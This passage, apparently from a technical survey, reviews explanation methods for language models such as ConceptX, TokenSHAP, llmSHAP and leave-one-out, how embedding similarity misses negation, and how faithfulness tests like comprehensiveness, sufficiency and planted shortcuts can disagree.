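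ConceptX is a variant that replaces word counts with sentence embeddings. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, score only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and leave function words in place. To exclude a word, ConceptX can delete it or, to keep the prompt grammatical, replace it with a neutral word or an antonym. It can also compare the answers with something other than the original answer, such as the word "woman" to find the source of a gender stereotype.

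On prompts ending with "You are a woman" or "You are a man", ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of cases, and TokenSHAP did so in under 10%. The comparison favours ConceptX because it ranks only content words, while TokenSHAP ranks all words. In a 15-word prompt with six content words, a random ranking would put the gender word in the top two 33% of the time among content words and 13% of the time among all words.

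Amara and colleagues also asked each method which word drove the sentiment of a film-review sentence, removed that word and measured the change in the predicted sentiment:

| How the word was chosen | Explaining Gemma-3-4B | Explaining Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| Best version of ConceptX | 0.297 | 0.253 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 0.417 | 0.417 |

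They suggest that TokenSHAP did better on Gemma because Gemma relies on words like "not" and "without", which ConceptX doesn't score. The test can't show whether this is true, because a separate RoBERTa classifier predicted the sentiment before and after the removal. The figures therefore measure how much each word mattered to RoBERTa, not to Gemma or Mistral. GPT-4o mini did best, although it didn't run either model on altered prompts.

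The ConceptX faithfulness test keeps the highest-scored words, has the model answer again and measures the embedding similarity between the new answer and the original. ConceptX calculates its scores from the same kind of similarity, so it has the same advantage on this test that leave-one-out has on a deletion test. If the embeddings don't reflect a change in the answer, neither the explanation nor the test result will reflect it.

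### What llmSHAP's "gold standard" measures

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, compare faster methods with what they call a gold standard. They gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was one feature, and the value function was the embedding similarity between answers. The gold standard was the Shapley values computed from all subsets of symptoms. They then used cosine similarity to compare those scores with three alternatives:

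- leave-one-out
- a sliding window, which computes Shapley values for three neighbouring symptoms at a time while keeping all the others
- a cached version, which computes Shapley values for all the symptoms but generates only one answer per subset and reuses it

For ten symptoms, the gold standard needs 10,240 answers, the cached version 1,024 and the sliding window about 64. The cached version stayed closest to the gold standard as the number of symptoms changed, while leave-one-out fluctuated the most.

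This is a fair test of approximation, because all the methods use the same value function, but it doesn't test whether the gold standard is a good measure of importance. Suppose removing a symptom changed the diagnosis to a different disease with a very similar embedding. The gold standard and a perfect approximation of it would both give that symptom a low score.

The gold standard is also noisy. It generates a new answer each time it evaluates a subset, and those answers vary at temperatures above zero. The proof that Shapley values add up to the total change relies on each intermediate value appearing once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Two different answers for the same subset don't cancel, so the scores may not add up to the total change. Caching the answers fixes this, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is.

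### Matching passages to the answer

Passage matching is meant for models that answer from documents. It embeds each source passage $s_j$ and the answer $r$, then scores the passage by

$$\cos\big(E(s_j),\,E(r)\big)$$

In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used sentence-embedding similarity as a baseline, computed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small encoder. Their method, which is unrelated to TokenSHAP, did much better on every test. The results cover different language models.

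| Test | Measure | Embedding similarity | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| QuoteSum | Accuracy | 53.4% | 91.3–92.5% |
| Verifiability-Granular | Accuracy | 70.1% | 82.2–84.8% |
| KV Retrieval | Accuracy | 57.8% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | F1 score | 0.094 | 0.417 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Fall in log-probability | 0.46 | 1.01–1.33 |

The weakness is clearest in KV Retrieval, where the context is a list of randomly generated keys and values and the task is to find the value for one key. An ordinary text search would find every answer, but random keys and values carry little of the meaning that a sentence encoder is trained to represent.

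Most of these tests check whether a method finds the passage that supports the answer, which may not be the passage the model used. A model can answer from memory, or from one of two passages that contain the same fact. The CNN/Daily Mail test comes closer to measuring influence, because it removes the highest-scored sentences and records how much less likely the model's original summary becomes. Embedding similarity did worst on this test among the methods tried on Llama. ContextCite, which learns sentence scores from random removals, reached 1.38 to 1.48, but it is designed to predict this kind of change.

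TokenShapley also explains the language model only indirectly. It stores each context token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain an answer token, it looks up the stored entries with the most similar preceding words. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. The Shapley values therefore describe this lookup procedure. This suits answers quoted word for word, but a source that the model paraphrased may get no credit.

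### What encoders treat as similar

All these uses depend on which texts the encoder represents as similar. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), that depends entirely on what the encoder was trained to do. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that one similarity score can mix shared meaning, relatedness, relevance and simple word overlap. A cosine of 0.90 therefore does not mean the same thing for every encoder.

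Negation is the best-studied case. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) tested 60 encoders on pairs of sentences that differed in about one word. They replaced a word with a synonym in some pairs and added or removed "not" in others. Because unrelated sentences can also have a high cosine similarity, they adjusted each encoder's scores using its average similarity for random pairs.

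The results depended largely on the training data. Encoders trained to match questions with answers were barely sensitive to negation, probably because a negated answer still answers the question. Most encoders trained on paraphrases were very sensitive to it. Encoders trained on all available data, over a billion pairs of texts, were insensitive to it, and most of them placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. ConceptX and llmSHAP use an encoder from this last group, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Averages of GloVe vectors were also almost identical for a sentence and its negation, and VISTA's vector sums have the same direction as those averages.

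A good score on a standard benchmark doesn't rule this problem out. Chiang and colleagues found that only one of two encoders with average benchmark scores of 81.07 and 81.12 was insensitive to negation.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One such check, used in production, accepted all 56 edits that broke the meaning. The table shows how well that check's encoder separated different kinds of harmful edits from faithful rewrites. Each figure is the probability that a harmful edit moves the embedding more than a faithful rewrite does, so 0.5 is chance.

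| Harmful edit | First set of texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changes | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A constraint is deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Values this far below 0.5 mean the encoder usually gives a higher similarity score to a text with a changed number than to a harmless rewording. The samples are small, with 56 harmful edits and 15 faithful rewrites in total, but the pattern was similar in both sets.

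Word overlap explains much of this. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by changing most of the words. In Frias's texts, the average Jaccard similarity with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full rewrites. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same high overlap, the two strongest encoders distinguished them with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90. Those encoders represent the reversal, but differences in wording can hide it when overlap isn't controlled.

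This matters for comparing answers because language models often reword them. Deleting an irrelevant word from a prompt can produce the same answer in new words, while deleting an important one can change a single word of the answer. The irrelevant word may then get the higher score.

A pilot study in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) traced similarity scores back to pairs of tokens, one from each text. A few pairs could dominate the score, and the encoders focused mainly on nouns and verbs, although they needed most of the tokens for accurate predictions. Removing a "not" from an answer may therefore barely change its similarity score.

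A token's position can also matter because every encoder has a maximum input length and, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* notes, cuts off longer texts. Deleting a token after the cut-off can't change the embedding, so prompt re-embedding gives that token a score of exactly zero.

### When deleting "not" reverses the answer

Two sentences can have very similar embeddings even when one is negated. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about a grant programme, one saying that additional funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96. When one of the sentences is negated, the similarity rises to 0.98.

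Suppose this sentence is part of a prompt that asks whether more funding might be available. Adding or removing "not" should reverse the model's answer, while adding or removing "very well" should barely affect it. The prompt re-embedding formula gives the "not" edit a score of 0.02 and the "very well" edit 0.04.

Answer comparison can fail in the same way, even though it runs the model. A prompt might contain the rule "do not give the study drug to participants with chest tightness", which the model has to restate as an instruction. With the full prompt, the model answers "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Without "not", its answer begins with "Administer". Frias measured a cosine similarity of 0.9608 for exactly this change, so "not" would get a leave-one-out score of 0.04.

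The faithful rewrites in the same study had similarities between 0.869 and 0.993. A word whose deletion only made the model rephrase its answer could therefore score as high as 0.13, more than three times the score for "not". The explanation would highlight a word that didn't matter, and a faithfulness test based on the same encoder would detect little wrong with it.

### When semantic similarity is a reasonable choice

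Answer comparison makes the most sense for models that write free-form answers and don't give users access to probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither exposes log-probabilities. If the answer is a label, a number, or "yes" or "no", comparing the answers directly is better, because a reversal then counts as a full change. Embeddings are useful when an answer can be worded in many acceptable ways and the user cares about its general content.

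A user also needs to know how much the answers vary without any change to the prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, build this into their method. They replace a token with a close neighbour instead of deleting it, then collect several answers $Y$ to the original prompt and several answers $Y'$ to the altered one. The token's score is the energy distance between the two groups:

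$$2\,\bar d(Y,Y') - \bar d(Y,Y) - \bar d(Y',Y')$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers. If answers to the same prompt are 0.10 apart on average and answers to different prompts are 0.11 apart, the energy distance is only 0.02. Comparing one answer from each prompt would have given about 0.11, mostly from ordinary rewording. The method also gives a p-value for each token. Repeated sampling can make a small but consistent change detectable, though the change will still look small if the encoder barely represents it. Rauba and colleagues offer the method as an exploratory tool and support it mainly with illustrative examples.

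Some evidence from outside the embedding space suggests that answer comparison finds words that matter. Amara and colleagues used it to pick one word to remove from each of 1,113 prompts designed to get harmful answers from Mistral-7B, and a separate model judged the new answers. The share of successful attacks fell from 46% to 24%. Removing a random word lowered it to 38%, and removing TokenSHAP's choice lowered it to 31%. Asking GPT-4o mini which word to remove worked slightly better, at 23%, and took far fewer runs.

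An encoder that is sensitive to negation should help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains one on examples of negation and hedging, and compares it with earlier encoders trained for the same purpose. Such an encoder still needs testing on answers like those it will compare. Frias tried to repair the faulty check by accounting for word overlap. The revised check was 75% accurate on the texts used to fit it but 53% accurate on separately written ones, where guessing would give 50%.

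The other two uses suit narrower purposes. Passage matching can suggest which sources to examine first when there are too many to remove one by one. Prompt re-embedding is a genuine leave-one-out explanation when the encoder is the system being explained, as in a search engine that ranks documents by their similarity to a query. The scores then measure how much removing each word changes the query's embedding.

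## What can explanations be tested against instead?

Researchers can test an explanation against evidence they planted in the input, or against how the model responds when they change the input. With planted evidence, they know in advance which part of the input should matter, but the cases are artificial. Changing the input works on any text, but the result depends on how they change it. Common criteria can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

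### Planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes a test in which researchers add an artificial word to a classifier's training texts so that the word predicts the label. Suppose every training review containing "zorp" has a negative label. A model trained on these reviews will probably learn the shortcut, and the researchers can check by adding "zorp" to other reviews and seeing whether the prediction changes to negative. If it nearly always does, the word has a large effect on the output, and a faithful explainer should rank it near the top.

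The check matters because high accuracy doesn't show which evidence a model uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where it was meant to use objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explainer that correctly ignored the centre would have failed a test designed on the assumption that the network used both.

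A successful check shows that "zorp" is enough to change the prediction, but other words may still affect it. An explainer that ranks "dreadful" above "zorp" in one review therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

### Networks built by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by setting a network's weights themselves instead of training it. Their main network looks at an image with several coloured patches on a plain background and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. To recognise a target colour with red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$, it computes the following for each pixel $(r, g, b)$:

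$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

$I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r = R$ and 0 otherwise, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $C$ is therefore 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of the reported colour counts equally in favour of the answer, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

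An explainer passed the test if its F1 score was at least 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully the attribution covers those pixels. Integrated Gradients passed with the true background colour as its baseline but failed with black, a common default only slightly darker than the background. Deep-SHAP highlighted the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the researchers ignored signs.

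The result for Integrated Gradients partly reflects how the researchers defined the correct answer. They defined a pixel's relevance by what happens when it replaces the background or the background replaces it, which favours a baseline of the background colour. In a text classifier, nobody knows which baseline is equivalent to the background colour.

If a method fails on this network, it isn't reliable for every network of its kind. Passing is much weaker evidence of reliability, because a trained network may behave differently. The study also covers only images and doesn't include transformers.

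### Grammar as the answer key

Subject-verb agreement allows a similar test on real sentences. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the verb "smile" must agree with "officers", not with the nearer noun "skater". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a dataset of about 29,000 such examples. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms, using only examples where the model chose correctly.

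The comparison mainly covered methods that work backwards through the layers to divide the output score among the tokens. LRP and ALTI-Logit treat the attention weights as fixed, while AttnLRP also passes some of the score through the calculation of those weights. The table shows how often the subject was among each method's top two tokens.

| Explainer | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
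| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Plain gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The plain gradient ties for first place on BERT but barely beats random scores on Llama. Arras and colleagues don't know why the results differ so much between model families. A researcher who validated the plain gradient on BERT would have been wrong to rely on it for Llama, even for the same grammatical task.

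Grammar determines which word should control the verb, but a model can predict the right verb for another reason. In "These officers smile", "these" also shows that the subject is plural. Restricting the test to correct predictions doesn't rule this out. A direct check would change only the subject from plural to singular and see whether the predicted verb changes.

The answer key can also mark a correct explanation as wrong. In example heatmaps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gives a high score to the begin token as well as to the subject. If the output depends on the begin token, that score is correct, but the test counts it as a mistake.

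Errors in the answer key can change scores substantially. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank was about 0.60 on that benchmark, but Arras and colleagues found 0.81 with corrected answers. This measure is 1 if the subject always ranks first and ½ if it always ranks second.

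### One decisive example in a prompt

Language models often learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* tests whether explanation methods can find the one example that shows which rule the model should follow. In one task, the prompt contains examples such as "a a → a a a a", which fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only "t t t → t t t t t" shows that the rule is to add two.

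The researchers tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks of this kind. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks, then kept only the questions that the models answered correctly. Leave-one-out, applied to whole examples, generally found the decisive example most often. The plain gradient usually did better than gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients did worst of the three. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models.

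Leave-one-out should have identified the decisive example easily, because the question has no definite answer without it. The table shows the method's results on Gemma-2-2B. The middle column gives the share of questions on which the model followed its preferred rule when the decisive example was missing.

| Task | Followed preferred rule | Leave-one-out ranked the example first |
|---|---:|---:|
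| Choose a letter by position or by difference | about 99% | 56.0% |
| Classify by verb or by object | 100% | 50.3% |
| Classify by tense or by article | 98% | 50.0% |
| Classify by adjective or by capital letters | 69% | 51.1% |
| Add or multiply letters | 66% | 92.2% |

Without the decisive example, the model nearly always fell back on the same rule in the first three tasks. That rule was correct for half of the questions, so removing the example hardly changed the answer to them. If leave-one-out guessed on these questions and found the example in the other half, it would rank the example first slightly more than half of the time, which is close to what happened. So leave-one-out may have described the model correctly while the answer key was wrong about what the model needed. This can't be the full explanation, because the model was similarly undecided between the rules in the last two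 tasks, but leave-one-out did far better on one than on the other.

Results on this test can also change when the model writes out its reasoning. When an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B was asked to reason step by step before answering the adding task, leave-one-out ranked the decisive example first among the prompt's examples only 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and assigned 82% of its total score to the written reasoning. That may accurately describe the last step, since the model could take the answer from its own reasoning.

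An explainer's best settings may not carry over from one model to another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* found that a mask-token baseline worked best for Integrated Gradients on BERT, while padding and zero embeddings performed about as well as each other. Models like Gemma have no mask token, and on Gemma-2-2B zero embeddings consistently beat padding.

Planted tests also usually have one decisive cue, as the hidden-password test does, while ordinary text, such as a long review, may contain dozens of weak cues that overlap. An explainer that can find one decisive word may still divide credit badly among many weak ones. Planted tests are therefore better for finding faults in an explainer than for confirming that it works on ordinary text.

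### Measuring the model's response

Tests that change the input don't need an answer key. Let $s(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicts, and let $R$ be the set of tokens that an explainer ranks highest. Two common criteria are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without the tokens in $R$, and $x^R$ contains only those tokens. High comprehensiveness is good because it means removing the selected tokens greatly lowers the probability. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the selected tokens alone keep the probability high.

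Infidelity tests the scores themselves, not just the choice of top tokens:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Infidelity is the average squared error from using an explanation's importance scores to predict how the model's output changes when the input is randomly changed, so lower is better. The prediction is $\phi^\top I$, where $\phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is the change to the input. If the change removes words, $\phi^\top I$ is the total score of the removed words.

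The review with "superb", "wonderful" and "funny" shows how these criteria can conflict. The table uses the review's score in place of a probability and takes each explainer's top two words. Its infidelity values come from removing one word at a time. Leave-one-out ranks "funny" first and ties the other two, so either can be its second word.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
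|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley values | **1.0** | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.3 | **0.0** | **0.00** |

Shapley values select "superb" and "wonderful". Removing both lowers the score from 1.3 to 0.3, but keeping only those two loses the effect of "funny". Leave-one-out selects "funny" and one of the substitutes, which are enough for the full 1.3. Leave-one-out has zero infidelity when words are removed one at a time, because it computes its scores the same way.

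### When the altered text is unnatural

Deleting the important words from a sentence can leave a fragment like "the is but". If the probability of the model's prediction then falls, the deleted words may have supported it, or the model may be responding unpredictably to broken text.

Zhang and colleagues could separate these explanations because they knew exactly how their network worked. They built a version that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. Any colour outside the design activates extra channels with random connections to the layers that count pixels. They then ranked explainers by their F1 scores against the known answer and by three tests that alter the image:

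- **Insertion** adds pixels in order of importance and tracks the output.
- **Deletion** removes pixels in the same order.
- **Sensitivity-N** removes random sets of pixels and correlates their total importance with the change in output.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking of the explainers and the ranking by known answers.

| Test | Erratic response to unfamiliar colours | No such response |
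|---|---:|---:|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

When the network responded erratically to unfamiliar colours, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to which explainers were right. Without the erratic response, the correlation was still only 0.42, so unfamiliar inputs are not insertion's only problem. These figures are imprecise because they are rank correlations over only about seven methods, some in more than one version. Still, all three tests got worse with the erratic response, which was the only thing that changed.

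Fine-tuning the model on texts with missing words is one way to make altered inputs resemble its training data, but the test then evaluates explanations of the fine-tuned model instead of the original. Other methods address the mismatch between altered inputs and training data without changing the model.

### Fluent replacements

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) replace important words instead of deleting them. They mask the 10% of tokens that an explainer ranks highest and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps so that the text fits a different label. If the explained model's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to 50% in total. An explainer does well if the prediction changes after few replacements.

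To measure how natural the altered texts were, they counted how many were less likely, according to the explained model, than 99% of the original sentences. These are the results for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B on film-review sentences:

| How the test alters the top tokens | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Editor based on Pythia-1.4B | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Editor based on GPT-J-6B | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
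| Deletes them | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Blocks attention to them | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Replaces them with an "unknown" token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Deletion is especially problematic for comparing explainers because it doesn't affect them all equally. Removing Kernel SHAP's top tokens produced unnatural text four times as often as removing the gradient norm's. A deletion test could therefore give an explainer a higher score just because removing its top tokens breaks the sentence.

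With a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task, almost none of the altered texts counted as unnatural, even those full of "unknown" tokens. The texts may still have been unnatural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unusual text, so the likelihoods it assigns may be a poor way to detect such text.

On the fine-tuned model, the Pythia-1.4B editor had to replace 33.5% of tokens on average when it followed the gradient norm and 44.6% when it followed random scores. Kernel SHAP (44.1%) and Integrated Gradients (45.7%) did no better than chance. But the researchers computed Integrated Gradients with only five steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20, so its poor result may come from a bad approximation. On the instruction-tuned model, the gradient norm's advantage over random scores shrank to about three percentage points.

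On the instruction-tuned model, the explainers' rankings were also similar across the three editors, with average correlations of 0.74 to 0.76. Their correlations with rankings from the other ways of altering text were only 0.48 to 0.57. This supports the idea that unnatural text distorts rankings, but the rankings from the editors could still be wrong, because the researchers trained all three editors in the same way and the editors may share errors.

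Fluent replacement also changes what the test measures. An editor can turn a review negative by replacing a neutral word with "awful", so the test partly measures where new words could change the prediction. This may differ from how much the original words contributed to the original prediction.

### Random baselines

Another repair accepts that altered text may be unnatural and compares each explanation with random selections altered in the same way. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top 20% of tokens and compute how much of the prediction survives:

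$$\frac{s(x^R) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

where $s(\varnothing)$ is the score for an empty input. In their example, a model gives a film review a positive probability of 0.78, two selected words alone give 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. The selected words therefore preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the prediction. The test repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Random scores should win about half of the time.

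Basu and Chakraborty alter the remaining words either by deleting them or by replacing them with passages from other texts in the dataset, a method called retrieval infill. They used both on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. For a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, attention scores appeared to be a good explanation with deletion, with a win rate of 86.4%, but did worse than chance with infill, at 42.6%.

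That 44-point gap is extreme. Across 21 combinations of models and short-text datasets, the median gap between deletion and infill for attention scores was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of the combinations. On long film reviews, infill mostly gave the higher win rate, and the same Llama model scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it more than replacing the words does.

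They recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. But deletion and infill test somewhat different things. After deletion, the selected words only have to support the prediction on their own, while after infill they have to outweigh new text that may support a different prediction. Both tests keep the selected words and change the rest, so even close agreement is evidence only about whether the selected words are sufficient for the prediction, and doesn't show what would happen if they were missing.

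Random baselines reveal failures that a raw score could hide. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explainer had win rates below 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful". That label is too strong for most of them, because only two were below 40%, and a win rate of 49% is better described as no better than random.

The win rates also had almost no correlation with how well explanations matched the words people highlighted in e-SNLI (below 0.04 in absolute value for each of the three models tested). Human highlights would therefore have been a poor substitute for the test.

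### Controlling how many words remain

A test can also favour an explainer just because the explainer's scores are high on average. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency uses each token's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. It replaces the embeddings of the dropped tokens with zeros and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A higher soft sufficiency is better.

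An explainer with higher average scores keeps more of the text, so the output changes less. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Six established explainers kept only 8 to 21 words and scored 0.032 to 0.089, so the original measure ranked all six below random scores.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

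$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is token $i$'s score. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53. The order stays the same, but the test keeps more tokens. Repeating the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the result.

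After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still had a higher average than at least two established explainers on each model. Either those explainers are poor at finding everything that matters, or the corrected test still has a problem, possibly because inputs with some embeddings set to zero remain unlike ordinary text, a limitation that Huang and Chan acknowledge.

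### When the criteria disagree

Better ways of altering text won't make all the criteria agree, because the criteria ask different questions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with a small model that has four inputs and an output of 20. It compares three attributions, selecting the top two inputs from each:

| Scores for the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
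|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The model is known exactly and the calculations involve no sampling, so measurement error can't explain the conflict.

According to the paper, an explanation doesn't make a definite claim until someone decides how to use it. A set of highlighted words might mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. The paper describes each criterion by three components:

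- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the test uses.
- **Assessment:** which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the test combines the results into one number.

Infidelity, for example, uses randomly altered inputs, squares the error in each predicted change, and averages the results. The paper argues that the intended use of an explanation should justify these choices.

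*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* uses the example of the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the model's input features. *Navigating Disagreement* argues that the reference applicant's score should be close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short of it. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this choice, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

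How to treat interacting factors is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But the applicant could remove all 4 points by fixing either the credit history or the credit use, which is more than fixing missed payments or inquiries would remove. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

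Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting just one then changes nothing, as with "superb" and "wonderful", so the notice would mention neither. The purpose of the notice therefore helps to choose the reference applicant, but it doesn't determine how to divide the effect of factors that act together.
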